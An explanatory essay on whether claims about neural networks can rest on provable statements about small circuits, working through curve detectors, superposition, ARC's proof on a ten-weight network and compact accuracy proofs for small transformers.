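# Circuits as an epistemic foundation: can claims about large models be reduced to provable statements about small circuits?

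## What does it mean to call circuits an epistemic foundation?

A circuit is a small part of an artificial neural network, made up of a few of its units and the weights that connect them. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs, study circuits partly because they hope that firm knowledge about small parts could support claims about whole models. In *Zoom In*, an essay about the insides of an image classifier, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) suggested that statements about a small enough circuit are questions of mathematical reasoning, and that with enough effort researchers might break statements about a whole model down into statements about circuits. Circuits could then act as an "epistemic foundation" for interpretability, a level at which people can find out whether a claim about a network is true.

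Reducing claims about a large language model to provable statements is attractive because a theorem can cover every possible input. Testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried, and the model can receive far more prompts than anyone will ever run.

### Networks, weights and activations

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through successive layers of simple units, also called neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results, usually adds a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function. The usual function in this literature is ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the unit's activation, which depends on the input, while the weights are fixed once training ends. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce the network's error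 on examples, so nobody chooses them by hand or knows beforehand what a given unit will do.

Two units are enough for a circuit. Let both take a single number x, one with weight +1 and the other with weight −1, and let the output be the sum of their activations:

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|

If x is positive, the first unit gives x and the second gives zero. If x is negative, the first gives zero and the second gives −x. These two cases, along with the trivial case x = 0, settle what the circuit does for every real number, so no experiment could add anything. We can also predict how changes to the circuit would affect its output. For example, changing the weight −1 to −2 doubles the output for negative inputs and leaves it the same for positive ones.

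Language models today are mostly transformers, whose layout is more involved. The model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long vector of numbers. From there every layer adds something to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and all the layers communicate through it. Two kinds of component add to it. Attention heads copy information from one token's position to another's. MLP layers (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron) work on each position separately, multiplying by a matrix of weights, applying ReLU or a similar function, and multiplying by a second matrix. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer does this to the stream h:

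h_new = h + Attn(h) + MLP(h + Attn(h))

At the end a last matrix turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

Because each layer adds its output to the stream, we can write the final stream as a sum with a separate term for each component, which makes the components easier to study. But each term depends on earlier ones, because each component takes as its input the sum of everything before it. Elhage and colleagues were the first to attempt for transformers what the 2020 essay had begun for vision models. They started with models of at most two layers, and they left out MLP layers partly because they had had much less success in understanding them. GPT-3, a large language model of the time, had 96 layers and used both attention and MLPs.

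### Features and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that a direction in a layer's activations responds to. A direction is a weighted combination of units, and a single unit is the simplest case. The best-studied example in *Zoom In* is a family of units in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. Olah and colleagues call these units curve detectors because each one responds to curved edges at a particular angle. Together, they cover the full circle of angles.

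A circuit, in the essay's sense, is a set of such features together with the weights between them. Curve detectors get most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors one layer earlier. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects an early detector to a later one of the same orientation, with one weight for each relative position in the image, and the positive weights in that grid form a curve. The later detector therefore becomes active where short pieces of edge line up along an arc. Early detectors of the opposite orientation connect to it through negative weights, which inhibit it. Olah and colleagues could work this out from the weights without running the network on any images.

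Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the units detect curves. Four concern the units' responses: images optimised to excite them show curves, the photographs that excite them most contain curves, artificial drawings of curves activate them at the expected angles, and when a photograph is rotated, one detector's response weakens as its neighbour's strengthens. The other three concern the weights. The incoming weights implement a procedure for detecting curves, later units that depend on curves (circle detectors, for instance) use these units in the expected way, and a version with every weight set by hand behaves much like the original. Although this is a lot of evidence for one small family of units, Olah and colleagues concede that it does not fully rule out that the units also respond to some other, rare stimulus.

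These terms have since shifted in meaning. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) traces how researchers moved from circuits made of features to circuits made of whole transformer components, such as attention heads. It warns that the circuit researchers find depends on how they draw the graph, which variables they intervene on and how they measure success. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) allow either kind of node in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The definition of "feature" is also unsettled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions (any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a unit) and leaned towards the third without committing to it. Researchers can run experiments with a loose definition, but they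 need a precise one before they can prove a theorem about features.

### Ablation and faithfulness

Researchers mostly identify circuits by interfering with the model, because nobody can read off the whole of a large network as Olah and colleagues read off the curve detectors. Ablation means replacing the activations of some parts with other values to see what depends on them. The replacement may be zero, the part's average activation, or its activation on a different input, which is often called patching. Barez and colleagues distinguish two tests. A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if ablating it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives the ablation of everything else. Many researchers call a circuit faithful when it passes both tests. More generally, faithfulness is how closely a circuit or an explanation matches what the model computes.

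*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports tests of 16 small circuits, each found for a single prompt in the style of a simple children's story. With 20 neurons each, the circuits on their own reproduced the full model's probability for the next word almost exactly, with an average score of 1.01, where 1 is a perfect match. Ablating the circuit cut the word's probability to a median of 12% of its original value. For comparison, ablating 11 randomly chosen neurons on one prompt left the probability almost unchanged.

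Those results are good, but a score can exceed 1 because the neurons outside the circuit may, on balance, lower the word's probability. The circuit then matches the model's net effect but not its computation. For some prompts, the word also stayed fairly likely even without the circuit, which suggests that other pathways serve the same function.

Faithfulness also depends on the choice of replacement values. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses average activations but acknowledges the known objection that averages can put a model into states it never reaches in normal use. Its circuits do not fully pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing, in which the experimenter swaps in activations from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. A circuit is therefore faithful only relative to a particular measure and set of inputs.

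### The argument of 2020

*Zoom In* described interpretability as a field with no agreement on what to study, which methods to use, or how to judge results. It drew on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who held that a field without a shared paradigm struggles to make progress. Researchers with a background in deep learning wanted benchmarks, while those from human–computer interaction wanted user studies. Olah and colleagues proposed a third model, natural science, in which researchers study a network empirically, much as they would an organism, and their claims about it must be falsifiable.

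Why were so few people working that way? One reason, they thought, is that "robustly true statements" about the behaviour of a whole network are very hard to make. Networks are too complicated, and it is hard even to formalise what the interesting statements would be. The field had therefore drifted towards asking whether a method is useful, and away from asking whether what it tells us is true. Circuits were their way around the obstacle. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

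1. Claims about a circuit are falsifiable, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights are edited.
2. For small enough circuits, claims about their behaviour become questions of mathematical reasoning.
3. The price of this rigour is scope: statements about circuits cover much less than statements about the behaviour of the whole model.
4. It "seems like", given sufficient effort, one could break statements about model behaviour down into statements about circuits.
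5. If that can be done, circuits might give interpretability something like an epistemic foundation.

Olah and colleagues state the first three steps without hedging, but present the fourth as an impression and the fifth as a possibility that depends on the fourth. They give no example of a claim about behaviour broken down in this way. It therefore seems fairer to read the paragraph as a research programme than as a promise that later work has kept or broken. Different evidence bears on each step.

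Step 1 has to be tested experimentally, by predicting what an edit will do and then making the edit. Ablations like those above are a coarse version of this test. The hand-set curve detectors are a finer version, since whoever sets every weight has committed to a full account of how the circuit works. When a duplicate pathway takes over after an ablation, the claim that the circuit was necessary has failed, which at least shows that experiments can refute such claims.

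A theorem about a trained circuit would support step 2, but proving one requires a precise specification, a mathematical statement of the property to be proved, as well as a small enough circuit. The absolute-value circuit is easy to reason about because it has two units and its specification fits on one line. For the curve detectors, no agreed formula picks out the photographs that contain a curve, so "this unit detects curves" is not yet a mathematical statement, however few weights are involved. One can prove that the unit's activation exceeds some threshold on a precisely defined family of drawn arcs, but whether that amounts to detecting curves in photographs remains an empirical question.

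Step 3 is hardly in dispute, but it remains to be seen how much narrower the proved statement is in scope (which network, which inputs, which property and how exactly) than the claim people originally wanted. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives "a model will never lie" as an example of what safety researchers would like to be able to say. That claim covers every input, including ones unlike anything in training, and nobody has defined "lie" in terms of activations.

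The strongest evidence for step 4 would be a worked example in which a behaviour claim is derived from statements about a model's circuits, with everything outside those circuits also accounted for. A behaviour claim is a statement about what the whole model outputs over some range of inputs. Accounting for everything outside the circuits is the hardest part. Even for the curve detectors, Olah and colleagues mention a long tail of smaller connections, many of which they did not understand. A weight that is negligible on most inputs may matter on a few, and a claim that a model never produces some output has to hold on those few too. Evidence against step 4 would be a behaviour that depends on so many interactions between parts that every accurate account of it is as long as the network itself.

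How steps 1 and 2 support step 4 is also ambiguous. If the circuit statements are theorems and the behaviour claim is proved from them, it is a theorem too. If the circuit statements are well-tested empirical findings, the behaviour claim inherits the uncertainty of every one of them, and a large model has many circuits. The 2020 paragraph moves from the empirical version to the mathematical one with the words "in fact", without making clear which one step 4 needs.

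As for step 5, Olah later explained what sort of foundation he meant. It is a fallback. Mathematicians seldom work from axioms and programmers seldom think in machine instructions, but both can go down to that level, with effort, when they need to check something. In the same way he expected most of the interesting work in interpretability to use larger abstractions, with circuits underneath as the place where one can settle whether a claim is true. (Whether a science needs anything of this kind is an old dispute in philosophy.)

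He wants a fallback because researchers who start from a plausible guess about a network tend to find support for it even when it is wrong. Suppose someone guesses that a certain layer of an image classifier contains a dog-head detector, and trains a simple classifier on the layer's activations to look for one. The simple classifier may work very well even if the layer has no such detector, because a combination of the layer's snout, fur and eye detectors predicts dog heads accurately. Tracing the weights would show which detectors the layer has. The right evidence for step 5 is cases like this, where people settled a disagreement about what a model does by examining the circuit and could not have settled it otherwise.

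### Superposition

The argument works best if each unit has one meaning, but the essay itself reports that many do not. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues call such units polysemantic. If a unit with five meanings connects to another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections, which nobody can consider separately. A researcher can't say that the weight links wheels to cars, because it also links the other things the two units respond to.

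Olah and colleagues found a unit in one layer of InceptionV1 that responds to cars, with wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. The next layer has no such unit and instead spreads the car feature over several units that mainly respond to dogs. The researchers named this superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has units, and guessed that it frees units for more important tasks. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two rarely appear together.

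Elhage and colleagues reproduced the effect in a model small enough to analyse. It receives five features as five numbers, squeezes them into two dimensions with a matrix W, and tries to recover all five:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

What the model learns depends on how often the features occur. When all are present most of the time, the model keeps the two most important, at right angles, and drops the other three. When each is absent 80% of the time, it keeps four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it keeps all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

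An ideal pentagon, with five arrows of length one, shows how this affects statements about single features. Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is fully on, each of its neighbours reads about 0.31 although it is absent. The two arrows further off read −0.81, which ReLU turns into zero, and a small negative bias removes the 0.31 as well, so the scheme works when one feature is on at a time. But when two features that are not neighbours are both fully on, each reads 0.19, and the absent feature between them reads 0.62. A claim such as "this reading is high when the feature is present" holds on nearly all the inputs the model was trained for and fails on an identifiable set of others. Experiments on typical inputs would rarely reveal these failures, but a proof would have to bound the interference or exclude those inputs from the specification.

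High-dimensional spaces leave a lot of room for superposition. A layer with n units can have only n perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. How much real language models use this room is less certain than discussion in the field suggests. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis for such models, and point to work in which units took on several meanings even though the features did not outnumber the units. The cause matters less for the 2020 argument, because polysemantic units make the statements that steps 1 and 2 are about less precise, however those units arise.

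*Zoom In* already mentioned two possible remedies: "unfolding" a network into a larger one with purer features, or training networks that do not mix features. Researchers have since tried both. For the first, they built replacement networks, which imitate part of a model using sparse, readable features. Three years after the essay, Olah still described superposition as the foundational problem blocking most of what he hoped to build.

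### Three kinds of support for a claim

Claims about a network are supported in three ways, which differ in what they can rule out. A claim can therefore have support without being proved, although the word "foundation" may suggest that anything unproved is guesswork.

- A proof derives a statement from the weights by valid steps, and so guarantees it for every input that the specification covers.
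- An experiment on a sample runs the network on some inputs and generalises from the results to inputs that nobody ran.
- A deductive estimate, also called a mechanistic estimate, derives a number from the weights and structure of the network without generalising from sampled outputs, but makes approximations along the way that carry no guarantee.

The third kind is the least familiar. It goes back to *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), which examines reasoning that treats quantities as unrelated until there is reason to think otherwise. This often gives sensible estimates but can be wrong. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, has since applied the approach to networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) approximate the distribution of activations layer by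 layer through to the output, without running the network on any input. For untrained networks with random weights, this often estimates the average output more accurately than sampling does with the same amount of computation.

A trained network with only ten weights, from ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026), shows how the kinds of support compare. The network takes two numbers and has to indicate the position of the smaller. In experiments it errs about once in 13,000 tries, and establishing that rate by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs. ARC derived nearly the same figure from the weights. Its researchers proved that the difference between the network's two output scores is made up of a few linear pieces, found the narrow wedge of inputs where the difference has the wrong sign, and calculated the wedge's size. They have not done anything comparable for a model of the same family with 432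 weights.

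## How does a claim about a small circuit become a theorem?

The ten-weight network from AlgZoo is small enough that a reader can follow the whole proof. ARC calls it M(2,2) because it has two hidden units and reads a sequence of two numbers. Its task is to find the position of the second-largest number, which in a sequence of two is the smaller one. It is a recurrent network, so it reads the numbers one at a time, applies the same weights at each step, and carries its hidden activations over to the next step. Two weights connect the input to the hidden units, four connect the hidden units to themselves and each other, and four connect the hidden units to two output scores, one for each position. The network has no biases. Its answer is the position with the higher score.

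### A version with weights set by hand

ARC's analysis of the trained network also produced a version in which every weight is +1 or −1, and it is easier to begin there. Call the hidden units A and B, and the two numbers x₀ and x₁. Both units start at zero, so after the first step they depend only on the first number:

A = ReLU(x₀), B = ReLU(−x₀)

At the second step, each unit receives the second number as well as the old values of A and B:

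A′ = ReLU(−A + B + x₁), B′ = ReLU(A − B − x₁)

If x₀ is positive, then A = x₀ and B = 0. If x₀ is negative, then A = 0 and B = −x₀. Either way A − B = x₀, so the second step simplifies to:

A′ = ReLU(x₁ − x₀), B′ = ReLU(x₀ − x₁)

The first score is A′ − B′ and the second is B′ − A′. By the same reasoning as before, these come to:

score₀ = x₁ − x₀, score₁ = x₀ − x₁

When x₀ is the smaller number, score₀ is positive and score₁ is negative, so the network picks the first position. When x₁ is smaller, the signs swap. That completes the proof that the network is right on every pair of unequal real numbers. (For equal numbers both scores are zero, but then the question has no right answer either.)

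If x₀ = 3 and x₁ = −2, then A = 3 and B = 0 after the first step. After the second step, A′ = ReLU(−3 + 0 − 2) = 0 and B′ = ReLU(3 − 0 + 2) = 5. The scores are −5 and 5, so the network picks the second position, where the −2 is.

### The trained network

Training does not arrive at weights as tidy as these. ARC therefore began by rewriting the trained network in a standard form. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), so one can multiply all the weights going into a hidden unit by c and divide all the weights coming out of it by c without changing the network's output on any input. (A unit's weight to itself both goes in and comes out, so it stays the same.) With the right c for each unit, the input weights become exactly +1 and −1, as in the hand-set version. The second step then has four positive numbers where the hand-set version had ones:

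A′ = ReLU(−p·A + q·B + x₁), B′ = ReLU(r·A − s·B − x₁)

ARC read off from the weights that p and s are at most 1, while q and r are at least 1. The output weights have the same signs as in the hand-set version, so A′ raises the first score and lowers the second, and B′ does the opposite. Since only the difference between the scores affects the answer, we can work with a single quantity, where u and v are positive:

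Δ = score₁ − score₀ = v·B′ − u·A′

The network is right if Δ is negative whenever x₁ is the larger number and positive whenever x₀ is.

The rest of the proof goes case by case. Each ReLU is either on or off, and while the pattern of on and off units stays fixed, Δ is a linear function of x₀ and x₁. Two units over two steps could produce 16 patterns, but only six occur when x₀ ≠ 0, and the case x₀ = 0 is easy to check separately. Each of the six occupies a wedge of the (x₀, x₁) plane with its point at the origin.

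| Inputs | Active at the end | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| x₀ > 0 and x₁ ≤ p·x₀ | B | v(r·x₀ − x₁) |
| x₀ > 0 and p·x₀ < x₁ < r·x₀ | A and B | (up + vr)·x₀ − (u + v)·x₁ |
| x₀ > 0 and x₁ ≥ r·x₀ | A | −u(x₁ − p·x₀) |
| x₀ < 0 and x₁ ≥ s·x₀ | A | −u(x₁ − q·x₀) |
| x₀ < 0 and q·x₀ < x₁ < s·x₀ | A and B | (uq + vs)·x₀ − (u + v)·x₁ |
| x₀ < 0 and x₁ ≤ q·x₀ | B | v(s·x₀ − x₁) |

In the four regions with one active unit, the ranges of the weights are enough to prove that the network is right. In the third row, for example, only A is active, so Δ is negative. In that region x₁ is at least r times x₀, and since r is at least 1 and x₀ is positive, x₁ is the larger number. The network is therefore right throughout the region, and the other three work the same way.

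The two regions where both units are active are harder, because they contain the diagonal x₀ = x₁, on either side of which the right answer differs. In the region with positive inputs, Δ changes sign where x₁ = k·x₀, with

k = (up + vr)/(u + v)

This is a weighted average of p, which is at most 1, and r, which is at least 1. The network is right throughout the region only if k is exactly 1, and the signs and ranges of the weights don't guarantee that. ARC found that the coefficients of x₀ and x₁ agree to about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048, in both regions. Suppose the coefficient of x₀ is larger by that much. For the pair (1, 1.0003), Δ is then proportional to 1.00049 − 1.0003, which is positive, so the network picks the second number although the first is smaller. The network is right on the pair (1, 1.001).

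All the errors therefore lie in two thin slivers next to the diagonal, one where both inputs are positive and one where both are negative. ARC draws the two inputs independently from a standard bell curve centred on zero, which makes every direction in the plane equally likely, so the error rate is the fraction of the full circle that the slivers cover. Lines of slope 1 and slope 1 + ε are about ε/2 radians apart, so the two slivers together cover about 1/2,048 of a radian out of 2π. That gives an error rate of one in 2π × 2,048, or roughly one in 13,000, which is very close to the rate ARC measured by running the network.

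A test on 10,000 random pairs would have about a 46% chance of finding no errors, and a tester might then conclude that the network is perfect. The proof shows that the errors exist and where they are. It also shows that they can be removed by setting p, q, r and s to 1, as in the hand-set version, which closes the two middle regions and eliminates the slivers.

### What the proof needed

"The position of the smaller number" is a complete specification because it gives exactly one right answer for every pair of unequal numbers, and anyone can work out that answer without consulting the network.

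The range of inputs matters just as much. For the trained network, the map of regions holds for all real numbers, but the figure of 1 in 13,000 holds only for numbers drawn from the bell curve. The network might be wrong half the time on pairs of almost identical measurements without contradicting that figure, because a far larger share of those pairs could fall in the slivers.

The proof also depended on having few cases to check. ARC describes its method as fairly "brute force" because it checks the regions one by one, after some work to reduce the number of checks. Six regions are manageable, but the number of regions grows exponentially with a network's depth, and ARC considers the approach unworkable for its 432-weight model.

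The rescaling of the weights is exact, so whatever holds for the rewritten network also holds for the trained one. Treating p, q, r and s as exactly 1, when they are only roughly 1, would make the proof simpler, but the theorem would then be about the hand-set network, which makes no errors, and would miss every error of the trained one. A proof can use an approximation only with a bound on how much it can change the result. The theorem is about real numbers, while a computer rounds, so a guarantee for the running program would also have to bound the effect of rounding.

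M(2,2) is a complete network, so nobody had to show that other parts of a model don't affect its circuit. The example therefore supports the second step of the 2020 argument, that claims about small enough circuits become questions of mathematical reasoning. It doesn't test the fourth step, which is about breaking claims about a larger model down into claims about such circuits.

### Curve detectors rebuilt by hand

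Cammarata, Goh and colleagues also set the weights of a far larger circuit by hand. They followed their essay *Zoom In* with two detailed articles on ten curve detectors in InceptionV1. *Curve Detectors* (2020) examines what the units respond to, and *Curve Circuits* (2021) explains how the weights produce those responses.

The circuit has around 50,000 weights, according to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, but its design is much simpler than its size would suggest. The first layers detect simple edges. Later layers combine edges into rough lines, then rough lines into proper lines and early curves, and then those into full curve detectors. The network contains many rotated copies of nearly the same unit, so understanding one copy largely explains the others. Shah says this reduces the amount to be explained about fiftyfold.

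To test this explanation, the researchers rebuilt the circuit from it. In the talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) described a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of units over five layers, ending in curve detectors. Shah adds that the weights were chosen without looking at the original network. The team then showed artificial curves to both sets of detectors, and *Curve Circuits* reports that the hand-written units approximate the originals across a range of radii and orientations. Neel Nanda writes in *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems, that the researchers also inserted the hand-written units into the model and recovered most of its original performance.

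This test is demanding because an explanation can sound convincing and still be too vague to build from, or leave out a step that everything else depends on. A program written from such an explanation would be very unlikely to produce units with the right responses at so many angles and sizes. The successful rebuild therefore makes it hard to argue that the explanation of curve detection is an illusion, or that curve detection depends mainly on weights the explanation leaves out.

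Rebuilding units from an explanation can't rule out that the originals do something else as well. The copy contains only what the explanation contains, so it lacks any further behaviour of the originals, and a comparison will reveal the gap only if somebody tries the right inputs. According to Shah, for example, the rebuilt detectors were not robust to colours and textures, unlike the originals. With M(2,2), by contrast, the hand-set network is better than the trained one, and the proof accounts for every input on which they differ.

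The first difficulty in proving the researchers' claim is that it lacks a definition of a curve. In *Curve Detectors*, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand according to whether they contained a suitable curve, an imperfect one, an opposing one or none, and compared the labels with the activations of one unit. Images that activated the unit strongly almost always contained a curve. Images with no labelled curve often activated it weakly, but when the researchers visualised what had driven the response, many of those images turned out to contain faint curves that Cammarata had missed. The researchers estimated that curves and imperfect curves together account for 55% of the unit's average activation, and attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. They may well be right, but the visualisation cannot fully settle whether the label or the unit is wrong, because it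 is built from the network's own earlier features.

The range of inputs raises a second difficulty. To check that the units respond to curves and not to any shape with the right orientation, the researchers drew sharp corners and gradually rounded them, and the responses grew stronger as the shapes became rounder. They chose corners because, they say, they could not systematically draw every possible shape. Even among simple arcs, which vary only in orientation and curvature, they found that barely perceptible changes could shift a unit's activation by several standard deviations. A unit that responds as expected at two neighbouring test points is therefore only weak evidence about the points between them. For M(2,2), by contrast, the linear formula for each region gives the value of Δ at every point in it.

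Later work has also changed how researchers describe what the rebuilt units are part of. *Curve Detectors* had already noted gaps in the angles that the ten units cover, and suggested that other units, which respond to curves at two angles, help to fill them. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a combination of many features with only a few active at a time. Gorton found additional curve detectors that fill gaps left by the individual units. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argues that the units and the autoencoder's features both give a "fractured view" of a single continuous representation of a curve's orientation, which one group of directions can capture as a whole. The rebuilding experiment took the ten units as given and tested whether the researchers understood how they work.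 These later findings don't contradict it, because an accurate copy of the units could not have shown whether they were the right parts to describe.

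## What does a proof about a whole small transformer cost?

M(2,2) is a whole model as well as a circuit. Even in a very small transformer, several components contribute to each output, so a proof about the model's behaviour has to combine statements about all of them. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), a project funded by ARC, gives such proofs for a family of small transformers. It reports how much computation each proof takes and how much accuracy it guarantees, which we can compare with the models' known true accuracy.

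### The models and their parts

Each model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It is a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP layer. It represents each number as a vector of length 32 and has 8,320 weights in total. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these models from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible ones. On average, the models are right on 99.92% of all sequences. The researchers kept the sequences to four numbers so that they could try every input and compare each guarantee with the model's true accuracy.

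The model gives its answer at the last position, where the attention head gathers information from all four positions. The score of each candidate answer c is exactly

score(c) = a₁·V₁(c) + a₂·V₂(c) + a₃·V₃(c) + a₄·V₄(c) + D(c)

The shares of attention, a₁ to a₄, come from the QK circuit, named after the head's query and key matrices. It gives each position i an attention score qᵢ, which depends on the number there, on the position itself and on the last number in the sequence. A function called softmax then turns the four scores into shares that add up to 1:

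aᵢ = exp(qᵢ) / (exp(q₁) + exp(q₂) + exp(q₃) + exp(q₄))

The OV circuit, named after the output and value matrices, gives Vᵢ(c), the amount that position i would add to the score of c if it got all the attention. So the OV circuit determines what the head copies from the positions that the QK circuit makes it attend to. D(c) is the direct path from the last number to the output, which bypasses the head.

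This split goes back to Elhage and colleagues' work on transformer circuits, and it is exact. Multiplying out the weight matrices in advance gives three tables of 64 × 64 entries: the attention score for each pair of numbers, how much each number adds to each answer through the head, and how much the last number adds to each answer directly. Two smaller tables hold the effects of position.

The tables make it fairly clear how the model works. Raising a number by one raises its attention score by about 1.24 on average, which multiplies its weight in the softmax by about 3.4. For example, in the sequence 12, 3, 10, 11, the 12 gets about 73% of the attention, the 11 about 21%, the 10 about 6% and the 3 almost none. In the OV table, every number above about 6 adds more to its own output score than to any other, so the head copies whatever it attends to. Position matters very little, and the direct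 path is also weak. When the researchers set position's effect on attention to zero, mean accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

### From an explanation to a guarantee

So far this is an ordinary explanation, supported by inspection and ablation. Gross and colleagues wanted to turn it into theorems of the following form:

average of f(right answer, model's output) over all inputs ≥ b

The function f can be any mathematically specified measure of performance. Here f is 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong, and every sequence counts equally, so b is a guaranteed accuracy.

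Each proof has two parts. The first is an argument, written by hand, that a certain program never returns more than the true accuracy, whatever weights it is given. The second is a record of that program running on one model's weights and returning b. The record makes up nearly all of the proof's length, since listing the weights alone takes more room than the argument. Gross and colleagues therefore measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run and by how fast that number grows with the size of the problem.

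Two such programs are easy to write. One returns 0 without reading the weights, which is a valid but vacuous bound. The other runs the model on every sequence and counts the right answers. Any program in between has to avoid running the model on most inputs, so it must make some assumption about what it does not examine. The bound is guaranteed to hold only if the program assumes the worst case. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. It replaces values with whichever ones would lower the model's accuracy the most, rather than with zeros or averages. If the model would still be right after this replacement, it must be right on every input that the ablation covers.

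### What each strategy buys

The researchers devised 102 strategies: brute force, one whose computation grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, and 100 variants that need less computation. The table gives averages for some of these strategies over the 151 models. In the formulas, v is the number of possible inputs at each position (64), k is the length of the sequence (4) and d is the length of the vectors (32).

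| Strategy | Cost grows like | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | vᵏ⁺¹kd | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | v³k² | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | v²k² + v²d | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without the mean-plus-difference trick | v²k² + v²d | 2²¹ | 0.349 | 2¹³ |
| Simplified QK circuit | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 2²² | 0.675 | 2¹² |
| QK circuit and direct path at lowest cost | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 0.283 | 2¹³ |

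**The cubic proof** compares the right answer with each wrong one. When the head attends to a number in the sequence, that number favours the wrong answer over the right one by some amount, which may be negative. The head's total effect is the average of these amounts, weighted by attention. The model is right if, for every wrong answer, this average is negative by more than the most that the direct path and position can add in the wrong answer's favour.

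Putting all the attention on the most harmful number gives a valid bound, because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. But this assumes the head gives the maximum no attention, in which case the model would be wrong, so the guarantee drops to 0%. Gross and colleagues needed a worst case that is still consistent with how attention works. They found it in what they call pure sequences, which contain at most three different numbers: the maximum, the last number and one other, which may repeat.

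Some invented figures show why pure sequences are enough. Suppose the maximum favours the wrong answer by −20 with weight 1, and the last number by 0 with weight 0.1. The other two positions hold different numbers, one with +10 and weight 0.3, the other with +30 and weight 0.08. The weighted average is

(−20 + 0 + 3 + 2.4) / (1 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.08) = −14.6 / 1.48 ≈ −9.9

With two copies of the first number in those positions, the average is −14/1.7, or about −8.2. With two copies of the second, it is −15.2/1.26, or about −12.1. The average for the mixed sequence always falls between those of the two pure sequences, because its numerator and denominator are each halfway between theirs. (If the positions receive different amounts of attention, the numerator and denominator are no longer halfway, but the average still falls between.) So if the model is right on both pure sequences, it is also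 right on the mixed one.

There are only 87,360 ways to choose a maximum, a last number and a smaller third number, each with a few possible numbers of copies. For every maximum and last number, the program finds which third numbers are safe, assuming the worst about position. It then counts every sequence made up of safe numbers as correct. If 38 of 40 candidates are safe, it counts 38² of the 40² ways to fill two positions, or about 90%. The model may well be right on many of the rest, which is one reason the guarantee is 0.953 while the true accuracy is 0.9992, but the proof is about four million times shorter than brute force.

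The compute saved grows with the length of the sequence. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 models, including some that find the largest of 20 numbers. For 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average, which testing could not have established with certainty.

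The cubic proof is also an example of what step 4 of the 2020 argument needs, because it gets from the circuits to the whole model's accuracy without leaving anything out. The architecture makes this much easier than it would be in a deeper model. With one layer and no MLP, the head and the direct path both read straight from the input and neither depends on the other's output, so their contributions add up.

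To get below v³, the program can look only at pairs of numbers, not at every combination of three. This is possible because attention falls off so quickly that a number four below the maximum gets about 1/140 of the maximum's attention. The program therefore groups all numbers that are at least some gap below the maximum and assumes the worst about the whole group. It counts any sequence with another number inside the gap as wrong. For the model that the researchers examined most closely, the gap was usually between 1 and 5, and the program counted about 6.9% of all sequences as wrong for this reason.

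Finding the right gaps took more computation than brute force would have, at least with the simple method Gross and colleagues used. This search doesn't count towards the length of the proof, which only has to list the gaps and check that they work. The figures in the table therefore cover the work of checking a proof, but leave out the computation and researchers' labour that went into finding it.

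Working with pairs creates another problem, which the mean-plus-difference trick addresses. Suppose we need the smallest possible value of f(x, y) + g(y, z) but can only afford to go through two variables at a time. Let each variable take two values:

| | y = 1 | y = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| f for the two values of x | 10 or 11 | 0 or 1 |
| g for the two values of z | −10 or −9 | 0 or 1 |

The true minimum is 0, which occurs for both values of y. Minimising f and g separately gives a lower bound of 0 + (−10) = −10. This bound is valid but loose, because it uses y = 2 in f and y = 1 in g. We can tighten it by averaging f over x, which gives 10.5 for y = 1 and 0.5 for y = 2, then subtracting these averages from f and adding them to g. The minimum of g plus the average is 0.5, and the minimum of f minus the average is −0.5. These add up to 0, the true minimum, and we never had to consider x and z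 together.

The trick works when f varies a lot with y but little with x, and researchers can find where this happens by interpreting the model. The direct path, for instance, hardly depends on the last number, so replacing it with its average loses very little. Using such facts roughly doubles the guarantee, from 0.349 to 0.702, with about the same number of operations.

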